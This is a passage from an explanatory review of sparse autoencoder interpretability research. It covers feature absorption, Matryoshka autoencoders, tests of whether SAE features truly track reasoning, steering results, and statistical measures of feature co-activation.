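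Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in wider autoencoders and in those with a lower L0. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues used the same approach in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and reported a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit across a batch of tokens.

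The method probably undercounts absorption, because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the general feature fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then moved the letter information to a later token. But spelling is an extreme case of hierarchy. "Short" always starts with S, while few words imply deception or distress with the same certainty, so the rate of 0.49 shouldn't be applied to such concepts. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses the first-letter task to measure absorption, so most comparisons between autoencoders share this weakness.

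Absorption could explain part of the pattern that Tian, Tian and Hu found, since it also increases with width and decreases with L0. They describe it as a special case of poor sensitivity but didn't measure how many of their 82 features it accounts for. Increasing L0 has a drawback, though. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, first-letter features in autoencoders with a low L0 tended to miss many words but make few false detections, while those in autoencoders with a high L0 tended to miss fewer words but make more false detections, and no autoencoder matched the linear probe.

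### What Matryoshka autoencoders change

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, has groups of features that must work without the later ones. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B. The first 2,048 had to reconstruct the model's vector alone, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. Leaving out a small extra term, the loss adds up the errors:

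$$\sum_{m}\|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. Suppose "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" is in the last. If the general feature were silent on "short", the first four reconstructions would all lack the information about the letter, so silence now has a cost.

At an L0 of 40, this reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. The Matryoshka autoencoder needed one feature per letter on average, compared with three for BatchTopK. Absorption also occurred outside spelling, in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary autoencoder with 300 features had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". With 1,000 features, the corresponding feature stopped firing on "Lily", which now had its own feature. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 features had both a "Lily" feature and a feature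 for female names that still fired on "Lily".

The drawbacks were modest. The reconstruction explained 70% of the variance in the model's activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes another limitation, that separate training runs may not find the same useful features.

The nested loss also still allows absorption in some cases, because it protects a general feature only from features in later groups. If "starts with S" and "short" are in the same group, the incentive for absorption remains. A small group also may not learn the general concept cleanly. For example, an autoencoder might have a single feature and no biases or sparsity penalty. If a general concept is present on 30% of tokens, and each of two specific concepts is independently present on 40% of those tokens, the direction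 with the lowest squared error is the general concept's direction plus about 0.48 times each specific concept's direction. The feature would fire on every token with the general concept, but more strongly when the specific concepts were also present.

Fixing most absorption on the spelling task doesn't make features reliable overall. Tian, Tian and Hu found that the sensitivity of Matryoshka autoencoders also falls as width increases. Among the 65,000-feature autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka type had the lowest average sensitivity of the seven types before filtering, at 0.776. The filter removed half of its features, and the rest averaged 0.979, about the same as the other types. The 0.776 may reflect features that need long contexts, so it doesn't prove that Matryoshka features are worse. But these results give no sign that they are more sensitive.

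### Related concepts that never fire together

Absorption can make two closely related concepts look unrelated. In the first toy experiment, the general concept was present in 25% of the data and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. An autoencoder with complete absorption would give these counts for 10,000 tokens:

| | Concepts | Features |
|---|---|---|
| General | 2,500 | 2,000 |
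| Specific | 500 | 500 |
| Both together | 500 | 0 |
| Both together, if independent | 125 | 100 |

The concepts occur together four times as often as chance would predict, but their features never co-activate, meaning they never fire on the same token. A researcher who looked only at co-activation would conclude that the concepts exclude each other. If absorption were partial, that conclusion would depend on the threshold.

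A tester who suspects absorption can collect texts that contain the general concept but don't activate its feature, and see which other features fire strongly. If one of them has a decoder direction partly aligned with the general feature's, it may have absorbed the concept. In the toy case, the two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but the alignment can be slight in a real model, as with feature 1085, whose similarity with the probe is 0.12. Decoder similarity is also a poor way to screen for unreliable features in bulk. In Tian, Tian and Hu's sample, the correlation between a feature's sensitivity and its highest decoder similarity to any other feature was only 0.06. A tester can get much stronger evidence of absorption by removing the suspected feature and checking whether the model loses the general concept, as Chanin and colleagues did with " short".

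## When a feature fires on the wrong text

A feature can also fail in the opposite way, by firing on texts that don't contain its concept. This is hard to rule out for an abstract concept such as reasoning, because written reasoning has a recognisable style. Phrases like "let's see", "wait" and "therefore" are much more common in a language model's working on a problem than in a news article. A feature that fires on the working and not on the article may be responding to the reasoning or only to these phrases.

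Several research groups have compared reasoning with other text and described the features that differ most as reasoning features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML 2026), Ma, Liang, Chen and Sojoudi try to prove such descriptions wrong. They define a genuine reasoning feature as one that fires reliably on reasoning in many subjects and much less on other text. It does not fire on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and it still fires when someone rewrites the reasoning in another style.

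### One hundred candidates

The team began with the usual comparison. They took 1,000 texts from a reasoning corpus and 1,000 from the Pile, a large collection of general text, cut each to at most 64 tokens, and recorded every feature's maximum activation on each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

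The top 100 became the candidates, provided that each had a $d$ of at least 0.3 and passed two other statistical checks.

The team tested 14 main configurations, pairing each of seven model layers with each of two reasoning corpora. Three layers came from Gemma 3 4B, three from Gemma 3 12B and one from a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. One corpus, s1K, contains hard mathematics problems with worked solutions, and the other, General Inquiry, contains questions and answers on many subjects.

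The candidates were not strong detectors. In one configuration, the team also ranked features by the chance that a random reasoning text activates them more than a random ordinary text does. The best 100 averaged 0.667, where guessing would give 0.5. Many candidates therefore failed to meet the first part of the definition even before the team tested them on misleading text.

The two lists of candidates also overlapped little. For the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for s1K were also in the top 100 for General Inquiry. A feature for general reasoning should appear on both lists. Mathematics problems differ from general text in topic and notation as well as in reasoning, and the comparison can't separate these differences.

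The 64-token limit probably makes this worse. Truncation keeps only the start of a text, and reasoning traces tend to start with a stock phrase such as "Okay, so I have this problem". A feature that fired on a contradiction a thousand tokens later would have had little chance of being selected.

### Injecting a few tokens

For each candidate feature, Ma, Liang and colleagues found the tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning corpus. They inserted a few of these tokens into ordinary text and measured the feature's activation again. If a feature's top tokens were "Wait", "Let" and "Therefore", for example, the sentence "The museum opens at nine" might become "Wait Let Therefore The museum opens at nine". The new sentence contains no more reasoning than the old one, so a reasoning feature should not activate much more strongly on it.

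They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens. In some, they put three single tokens at the front of the text, scattered them through it or replaced existing words with them. In others, they inserted pairs or triples of tokens that had occurred together. For each method, they again used Cohen's $d$ to compare 500 texts with inserted tokens and 500 without. They then classed the feature by its largest effect.

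| Class | Cohen's d | p-value | Chance that an injected text scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | below 0.01 | 71% or more |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | below 0.01 | 64% to 71% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | below 0.05 | 56% to 64% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | any | below 56% if $d$ is below 0.2 |

The last column converts $d$ into the chance that a random injected text activates the feature more than a random untouched one, assuming normal distributions with equal spread.

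*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* reports that 45% to 90% of candidate features responded to injected tokens across its 14 main configurations. The abstract gives this range for all 22 configurations, but the other eight, which used three more models and two other ways of ranking features, ranged from 43% to 96%. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, gave 59% to 94% over 20 configurations, and some readers may still see those figures quoted.

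These percentages include features in the "weakly token-driven" class, so they say little about how strong the responses were. The results for the three additional models show how much this matters:

| Model and corpus | Average d, reasoning text | Average d, injected tokens | Any response | Large effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, s1K | 0.85 | 0.91 | 83% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, General Inquiry | 1.02 | 0.61 | 67% | 26% |
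| Gemma 2 9B, s1K | 0.71 | 0.29 | 46% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, General Inquiry | 0.76 | 0.29 | 43% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, s1K | 0.64 | 0.28 | 56% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, General Inquiry | 0.60 | 0.21 | 43% | 1% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, inserting tokens into ordinary text had about as large an effect as switching to s1K reasoning text. The effect was less than half as large in the Gemma 2 models, where hardly any features showed a large effect. A few words therefore don't explain most of the difference between reasoning and other text in those models.

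Chance can't explain many of the responses, even though taking the largest of eight effects makes false alarms more likely. With 500 texts on each side, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06. A feature that didn't respond to the inserted tokens would reach 0.2 less than once in a thousand tries with a given method, and less than once in a hundred with at least one of the eight. Real activations are more skewed than this calculation assumes, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

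The rule exaggerates how much a feature depends on tokens in general. For example, a feature with a $d$ of 0.1 for seven methods and 0.85 for the eighth counts as token-driven. In one Gemma 3 12B configuration, putting tokens at the start of the text was the most effective method for 70% of the features.

A significant rise also need not reach the level seen on real reasoning. For the same configuration, the paper gives the activations on all three kinds of text, using the most effective method for each feature:

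| Text | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 416.5 | 26.2 | 1,366.8 |
| Ordinary with injected tokens | 549.8 | 68.5 | 1,971.5 |
| Reasoning | 558.3 | 144.2 | 2,010.3 |

Token injection closes 94% of the gap between the mean activations but only 36% of the gap between the medians. The median is a better guide to the typical case because a minority of very large activations dominates the mean.

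Even a full response would leave some doubt. The banking feature fired on " bank" before the model had processed "river". Similarly, a model that has just processed "Therefore" may reasonably predict that an inference will follow. A feature for that prediction would count as token-driven, although it is related to reasoning. Inserting unrelated words in the same places would also help by showing how much of the rise in activation comes from disrupting the text.

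### Counterexamples in both directions

Features in the "context-dependent" class passed the injection test, so the team used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for subtler patterns. They tested up to 20 of these features per configuration with a repeated search:

1. Gemini receives the feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts that activate it strongly, with the activation on each token. It proposes a pattern that the feature might be detecting.
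2. It writes five texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning. A text counts as a false positive if its maximum activation is more than half the highest value the feature reached on the reasoning corpus.
3. It paraphrases strongly activating reasoning texts to keep the meaning and avoid the pattern, again producing five. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if its activation is below 5% of that highest value.
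4. The search ends when it has found three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds.

One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired on passages such as one in which the writer plans how to divide 17 sweets between two children. Gemini generated the hypothesis that the feature detects first-person planning, with phrases such as "I need to" and "I should". As predicted, the feature fired on texts about setting an alarm clock and assembling a bookshelf. It did not fire on a paraphrase that included the sentence "With 4 bananas and 2 buddies, division is the necessary operation." Another feature seemed to respond to words like "separately" and "individually", and it fired on instructions for packing china plates.

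None of the features examined in this way met the team's definition. This result alone is not very informative, because the search would usually reject a good but imperfect feature too. Suppose a feature responded correctly to 90% of the texts of each kind. Ten rounds allow 50 attempts to find each kind of error, and the search would find at least three of each about 79% of the time.

The speed of the searches is stronger evidence. The paper lists search lengths for 153 features from the main configurations, and 75% of the searches ended within two rounds. The imperfect feature would fail within two rounds only about 0.5% of the time, so most of the real features must have made errors far more often on Gemini's texts. Three searches reached the ten-round limit. Gemini wrote these texts to cause errors, though, so the results don't show how often the features would misfire on ordinary text.

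Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One false positive for the planning feature describes someone working out which car tyre looks low and where to find the recommended pressure. This seems to fit the team's own account of reasoning, which includes "deliberative planning". Conversely, some paraphrases leave out the reasoning in the original. In one original text, the writer thinks through which areas of AI have been most active lately. The paraphrase keeps only the conclusion that generative AI is advancing quickly, so a reasoning feature should not fire on it.

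The team reviewed the counterexamples by hand, but Gemini classified the texts as reasoning or not while it was searching for errors. A fairer test would have people sort the texts first, without seeing the activations. Running the same search on a feature with an undisputed label, such as one for Arabic script, would show how often the search rejects features that most researchers accept. The banana paraphrase would remain a counterexample under any such check because it plainly contains the division. It alone shows that "reasoning" is too broad a label for that feature.

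### Why sparse decoding might favour a cue

The ICML version of the paper adds a theorem that suggests why an autoencoder might learn the style of reasoning and lose the rest. It models the language model's activation vector on a reasoning text as

$$x = a\,v_1 + b\,g.$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a stable cue, such as a stock phrase, that is always present with strength $a$. The random vector $g$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It lies in the span of $k-1$ other directions, all perpendicular to $v_1$ and to each other. Its component along each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $b^2/(k-1)$, so the expected squared length of $g$ is $b^2$ regardless of $k$.

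The autoencoder's dictionary $W$ contains all $k$ directions. The code $z$ minimises the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty:

$$\|x - Wz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

Because the directions are perpendicular, each entry of $z$ can be worked out separately. The penalty shrinks it towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and removes it if it was smaller than that to begin with. The cue therefore keeps a strength of $\max(a - \lambda/2,\,0)$, while the expected squared size of what remains of the variation is limited by

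$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_{2:k}\|_2^2 \;\le\; b^2\,\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b},$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. As $k$ grows, $u$ grows with it and the limit falls very quickly.

For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, so the cutoff is 0.25. The cue's remaining strength is 0.75. If the variation has 4 directions, a typical amount along each is 0.5, and about 42% of the squared size remains. If it has 100 directions, a typical amount is 0.1, well below the cutoff, and only about 0.24% remains.

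A similar result holds for a TopK autoencoder. The share of the variation that it captures is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\big(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\big).$$

With $K = 10$ and 1,000 directions, this is about 17%. The effect requires only a large number of directions, not a hierarchy of concepts as absorption does.

The paper calls this analysis "stylized". The analysis assumes a perfect dictionary and does not address how training would produce one. Its directions are exactly perpendicular, which rules out superposition, and its code can take negative values, unlike real feature activations.

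The most important assumption is that the variation always spreads evenly over all the directions. Real reasoning might use only a few of them at a time, perhaps one for subtraction on one token and another for checking a special case on the next. In the example with 100 directions, if a single direction carried the full strength of 1 on each token, it would keep a strength of 0.75, just like the cue, and the suppression would disappear. The theorem doesn't establish which case is closer to real language models.

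The mathematics also doesn't require $v_1$ to represent wording. If the model had a single stable direction for "working through a problem", sparse decoding would preserve it just as well. The theorem gives a reason to suspect that features follow cues, but the evidence that they do comes from the experiments.

### Does steering show that the features are real?

Ma, Liang and colleagues also ran a small steering check on Gemma 3 12B. For each of the top three features for s1K in layer 22, they added the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream at twice the feature's maximum activation. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice science questions).

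| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract describes the changes as minimal, which fits only feature 578. The other two lowered the GPQA score by about 24 and 18 points, to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The steered model must often have failed to give a usable answer, which suggests that the intervention damaged its output generally. The check therefore provides little evidence about whether these features are involved in reasoning.

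Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) reached a much more positive conclusion in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, published at the AAAI conference. They used the same DeepSeek-trained Llama model and trained the autoencoder that Ma, Liang and colleagues later tested. They report that amplifying reasoning features raised benchmark performance by 2.2% and made reasoning traces 20.5% longer.

Galichin and colleagues chose their features by wording. They picked ten words that DeepSeek-R1 uses much more often in its reasoning than the reference solutions do, words that suggest hesitation or a change of approach. They then scored each feature by

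$$\text{ReasonScore} = s_{\text{near}}\,H^{0.7} - s_{\text{far}}.$$

Here $s_{\text{near}}$ is the feature's share of all features' average activation near these words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and $s_{\text{far}}$ is its share everywhere else. The factor $H$ runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the feature responds equally to all ten words, so it lowers the score of a feature that responds to only one or two. They read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to reflect uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

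They steered each of the 46 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using the same formula and strength as in the Gemma check. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4. They took the best nine, plus one that shortened the traces, and tested these on three benchmarks. This time they generated four answers to each problem and took a majority vote. The table shows four of the seven features for which they give results:

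| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per MATH-500 trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 3,900 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 4,700 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 3,600 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 3,400 |

The two headline figures come from different features, the 2.2-point gain from feature 4395 and the 20.5% increase in length from feature 16778. Both figures are for MATH-500, which Galichin and colleagues had also used to choose the features, so the gain is likely to shrink on new problems. That gain is 11 problems out of 500, or about one and a half standard errors if the two runs are independent. The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME, is four problems out of 30.

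Six of the seven features improved on the unsteered model in all three benchmarks, but every comparison uses the same unsteered results, so an unlucky baseline would make all the features look better at once. Repeating the unsteered runs would show how much the baseline varies. The change in trace length is easier to believe than the gain in accuracy, though the two don't always go together. Feature 61104, for example, had the best AIME score and made the traces shorter on all three benchmarks.

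The measurements in the two papers don't conflict. Galichin and colleagues steered a model trained to reason, using features they had screened for a benefit. Ma, Liang and colleagues steered a different model with three unscreened features. Even among the 46 features, three chosen at random would miss all nine helpful ones about half the time. Galichin and colleagues chose a steering strength of 2 after trying values from 1 to 8 on their own model, and 2 may be too high for Gemma 3 12B.

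The disagreement is over what the features represent. Galichin and colleagues describe theirs as responsible for the model's reasoning mechanisms. But a feature that only promoted words like "wait" could also lengthen a trace and sometimes improve the answer. Ma, Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing a model's end-of-thinking marker with "wait" substantially raised accuracy on competition mathematics. Steering doesn't test what makes a feature fire, so a cue feature could produce both sets of results.

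In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied a small set of features from a run in which a Pythia model reasoned step by step into a run in which it didn't. This raised the probability the model gave to the answer. The result is also causal evidence that the features influence the output, but it doesn't show what they respond to.

Another experiment by Galichin and colleagues provides the best evidence against a purely verbal explanation. They took an autoencoder trained on the base Llama model, which had no reasoning training, and trained it further in stages. They then counted how many of the 46 features had a close match, meaning a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When the base model processed reasoning traces, only 4% did. When the reasoning model processed them, 51% or 60% did, depending on the order of the stages. If the features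 merely detected words such as "wait", most of them should have had a match in the base model too, since it processed the same words.

The base model may have had these features in a different form. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to reason may rotate a direction enough for it to fall below the 0.7 cutoff. Applying token injection and paraphrasing to the 46 features themselves would be a more direct test. Ma, Liang and colleagues used the same autoencoder but selected their candidates by Cohen's $d$, so their results don't settle what these particular features respond to. Steering could also be compared with inserting "wait" into the trace. If both had the same effect on length and accuracy, there would be little reason to think the features do more than promote the word.

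Both papers test for reasoning in one feature at a time. Ma, Liang and colleagues accept that reasoning may instead be spread across many features, none of which would pass their tests alone. This would be true even if the features' combined activity tracked the reasoning closely.

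## Measuring which features fire together

If reasoning involves many features at once, a tester needs to find the ones that belong together. Testers usually start with co-activation, counting how often features fire together on the same token or within a longer stretch of text.

The tester builds the same table of tokens by features as for a probe prompt, usually from far more text, and replaces each activation with 1 if the feature fired and 0 if it didn't. If $B$ is the resulting table, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $B^\top B$ is the number of tokens on which features $i$ and $j$ both fired, and the diagonal gives the number on which each feature fired. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, so some will have striking scores by chance.

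### Scoring a pair

Suppose feature $i$ fires on $n_i$ of $N$ tokens, feature $j$ fires on $n_j$, and both fire on $n_{ij}$. If they fired independently, the expected number of joint firings would be $n_i n_j/N$. Four common measures use these counts:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i n_j/N} \qquad P(j\mid i) = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i} \qquad J = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i+n_j-n_{ij}}$$

$$\phi = \frac{N n_{ij} - n_i n_j}{\sqrt{n_i(N-n_i)\,n_j(N-n_j)}}$$

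Lift is the number of joint firings divided by the number expected by chance. The conditional probability $P(j\mid i)$ is the share of feature $i$'s firings in which feature $j$ also fires. Jaccard similarity, $J$, is the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation between the two columns of zeros and ones, so it is 0 for independent features and negative for features that fire together less often than expected by chance.

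The table applies these measures to two invented pairs in a corpus of 1,000,000 tokens.

| | Rare pair | Frequent pair |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which each fires | 2,000 and 1,000 | 300,000 and 300,000 |
| Tokens on which both fire | 500 | 100,000 |
| Expected if independent | 2 | 90,000 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lift | 250 | 1.1 |
| Conditional probabilities | 0.25 and 0.50 | 0.33 and 0.33 |
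| Phi | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Both pairs have the same Jaccard similarity, although the rare features fire together 250 times as often as chance predicts and the frequent ones hardly more often than chance. Jaccard similarity doesn't account for the overlap expected by chance, so two unrelated features that each fire on half of all tokens would score 0.33, higher than the rare pair. Conditional probability has the same weakness, since the frequent pair's 0.33 looks substantial even though the second feature fires on 30% of all tokens.

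Lift corrects for this but doesn't account for the amount of evidence. If two features each fire on ten tokens in a sample of a million and coincide once, their lift is 10,000. An autoencoder with 1,000 such rare features would have about 50 pairs like this by chance. Lift also can't exceed one divided by the firing rate of the more frequent feature, so if that feature fires on 30% of tokens, the maximum is about 3.3.

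Phi gives sensible values for both invented pairs, but it is low whenever one feature is much rarer than the other. Suppose a feature for animals fires on 10,000 tokens and a feature for otters fires on only 100 tokens, all of them among those 10,000. Phi is only 0.10 and the Jaccard similarity is 0.01, even though the animal feature always fires when the otter feature does. The tester can detect this relationship by computing the probability that the animal feature fires given that the otter feature does, which is 1. The conditional probability in the other direction is only 0.01.

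Statistical significance can't replace any of these, because in a large corpus even a very weak association is significant. If tokens were independent, the frequent pair's 10,000 extra joint firings would be about 48 standard deviations above chance.

All these measures ignore how strongly the features fire. Pearson correlation uses the activations $a_i$ and $a_j$ themselves, including the zeros:

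$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a_i,a_j)}{\operatorname{sd}(a_i)\,\operatorname{sd}(a_j)}$$

A few large values can dominate the correlation between two features' activation strengths. Suppose two features each fire at a strength of 5 on 1% of tokens, independently, and both reach 60 on a start marker that occurs once per 1,000 tokens. Their correlation is 0.94, almost entirely because of the marker, while phi is 0.09. The tester should therefore remove unreliable positions, such as this marker, before computing the correlation.

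Some researchers use mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one feature fired helps predict whether the other did. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) divides it by the geometric mean of the two features' entropies. The rare pair then scores 0.23 and the frequent pair scores 0.002. But two features that each fire on 30% of tokens and never together score 0.22, because when one fires, the other does not. Grouping features by this score alone could therefore put features that never fire together in the same group.

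### The same token, passage or position in the next layer

In the invented sentence about the flooded bank, the river and flood features both fire on " flooded" and on the full stop. The banking feature also fires in the sentence, but never on the same token as either of the other two. Counting by token therefore gives one co-activating pair, while counting by sentence gives all three.

Larger units capture shared topics better, but they also make unrelated features overlap more. A feature that fires independently on 0.6% of tokens would fire in 79% of 256-token blocks, and two unrelated features like this would both fire in 62% of blocks. Real firings cluster, so the overlap would be smaller. The expected count still has to be calculated using the same unit as the observed count.

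Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, counted co-activation in a biology textbook by sentence, paragraph, subchapter and chapter. They treated a feature as present in a sentence if its maximum activation there exceeded a threshold set for that feature, and as present in a larger unit if it was present in at least one of the unit's sentences. Before computing the Jaccard similarity between features at each level, they removed features for punctuation, formatting and general textbook prose, partly by comparing the activations with those on a history book and a geology book. Otherwise, these features would have filled the graph with links unrelated to biology.

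There are very few units at the chapter level. If two features each fire in only one chapter, and it is the same chapter, their Jaccard similarity is 1, even if they fire a hundred pages apart.

A tester can also pair a feature in one layer with a feature in the next, on the same token. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, did this for GPT-2 Small to build graphs spanning the whole model. They call the two conditional probabilities "sufficiency" (how often the later feature fires when the earlier one does) and "necessity" (how often the earlier one fires when the later one does). Both are only frequencies, despite their causal-sounding names. A high score between layers can also mean that the residual stream carried the same information forward unchanged.

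The studies also define firing differently. Balcells and colleagues count a feature as firing only when its activation is at least 20% of its maximum, which excludes weak activations and changes all later counts.

### A few prompts or a large corpus

A tester can run a handful of prompts and see which features fire together on them. This helps explain the model's responses to those prompts, but it doesn't show whether the features usually fire together.

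Suppose two features each fire on 2% of code tokens, independently of each other, and never on prose. Their lift is 1 in a set of prompts made up entirely of code, but 100 in a corpus that is 1% code, because both fire only in that 1%. Both figures are correct, but the higher one mostly reflects the fact that both are code features, rather than how they relate within code.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use this dependence on the corpus to study the corpus itself. They record each feature's maximum activation in a document and score pairs by normalised pointwise mutual information:

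$$\text{NPMI} = \frac{\ln(\text{lift})}{-\ln(n_{ij}/N)},$$

where the counts are now of documents. The score is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that always appear together. They then keep high-scoring pairs whose labels have little in common, since a link between "dog" and "pet" would surprise nobody.

To check the method, the researchers hid ten generated texts with planted associations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 texts from the Pile. The method recovered the associations, while a language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time. On a real sample of the Pile, features for questions and answers co-occurred with features for software because of discussions in the style of Stack Exchange, one of the Pile's major sources. Such a link comes from the Pile's contents and may not reflect any connection inside the model.

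A large corpus is also necessary because most pairs of features rarely fire together. Balcells and colleagues counted how many pairs in adjacent layers had ten or fewer joint firings, which they considered too few to trust. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs were below this threshold with 2 million tokens, and 86% with 10 million. They settled on 10 million after finding that Pearson correlations from 100 million tokens differed by only 0.00019 on average. But most of those correlations are close to zero, so the small average difference is weak evidence that the correlation for a particular rare pair is accurate.

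The absence of joint firings is even harder to interpret. Two independent features that each fire on one token in 10,000 would fire together about once in 100 million tokens. Seeing no joint firings in 10 million tokens is therefore almost no evidence that two such features fire together less often than chance would predict.

### Dense features

A few dense features fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. A feature that fires on 40% of tokens will be active on about 40% of the tokens where any unrelated feature fires, so it will appear near the top of almost any list ranked by raw co-activation counts.

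Researchers have disagreed about whether dense features are a flaw in the autoencoder. To test this, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, dense features still appeared. This suggests that the autoencoder learns dense features because the model's own activations contain dense signals.

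Dense features tend to fire with everything, and the main exceptions are among dense features themselves. Many come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A feature's activation can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. To find these pairs, Sun and colleagues multiply the cosine similarity between two features' encoder directions by the cosine similarity between their decoder directions, and take the highest product for each feature. If both similarities are −0.95, for example, the product is 0.90. Most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. An earlier workshop abstract, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that paired features never fire together. If each fired on 30% of tokens, their phi would be −0.43.

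Sun and colleagues could explain some of the dense features:

- Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- Some fire on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs but not on words such as "the" and "in".
- In the last layer, some promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. There were 21 of these, a fifth of that layer's dense features.
- Some affect how confident the model's next-token prediction is, without favouring particular words.

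Another group of features seems to change meaning from text to text. In one passage, a pair in layer 12 appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, it appeared to separate healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model with these features and had a language model judge which feature's examples the output matched. The judge was undecided in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text and in 71% when they came from other texts. If these features take their meaning from the context, an average co-activation score over a corpus would mix many different relationships.

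More than half of the dense features remain unexplained, and the individual features may not correspond to separate signals in the model. If two signals are present on nearly every token, an autoencoder can reconstruct them just as well from two mixtures of them. Consistent with this, the workshop abstract reports that autoencoders trained from different random starting points found the same dense subspace but different features within it.

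One proposed remedy is a training penalty on dense features. In a comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a reader objected that the penalty might split a real dense signal into rarer features, which would look more interpretable but represent the model less accurately. The retraining experiment supports this concern. For measuring co-activation, it is simpler to leave the autoencoder unchanged and report dense features separately.

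### Co-occurrence and decoder directions

A tester can also compare two features by their decoder directions, without running any text. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Geometry of Concepts* whether features that fire together also have similar directions. They used a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 41, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through the model, using at most 1,024 tokens of each, and divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens. They counted two features as co-occurring if both had an activation above 1 somewhere in the same block. They then applied spectral clustering, which groups features so that links are strong within groups and weak between them. They tried five measures of co-occurrence, including Jaccard and phi, and separately clustered the features by the cosine similarity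 of their decoder directions.

Splitting the features into two groups produced one that fired mainly on code and mathematics and another that fired mainly on English text. With three groups, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for longer scientific writing. The code and mathematics group appeared under all five measures.

Li and colleagues used two tests to compare the groups with the decoder directions, each with its own null model:

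| Test | Null model | Distance from chance |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the co-occurrence groups and the direction groups | Shuffle the labels of the direction groups | 954 standard deviations |
| Accuracy of a classifier that predicts a feature's co-occurrence group from its direction | Replace the directions with random ones | 74 standard deviations |

Both results are for phi, which matched the directions best. They rule out chance, but with 16,000 features even a modest relationship would be many standard deviations from chance. The null models also remove every kind of structure at once, so if dense features tended to share both groups and directions, for example, that would count as agreement. Shuffling labels only among features of similar density would be a stricter test.

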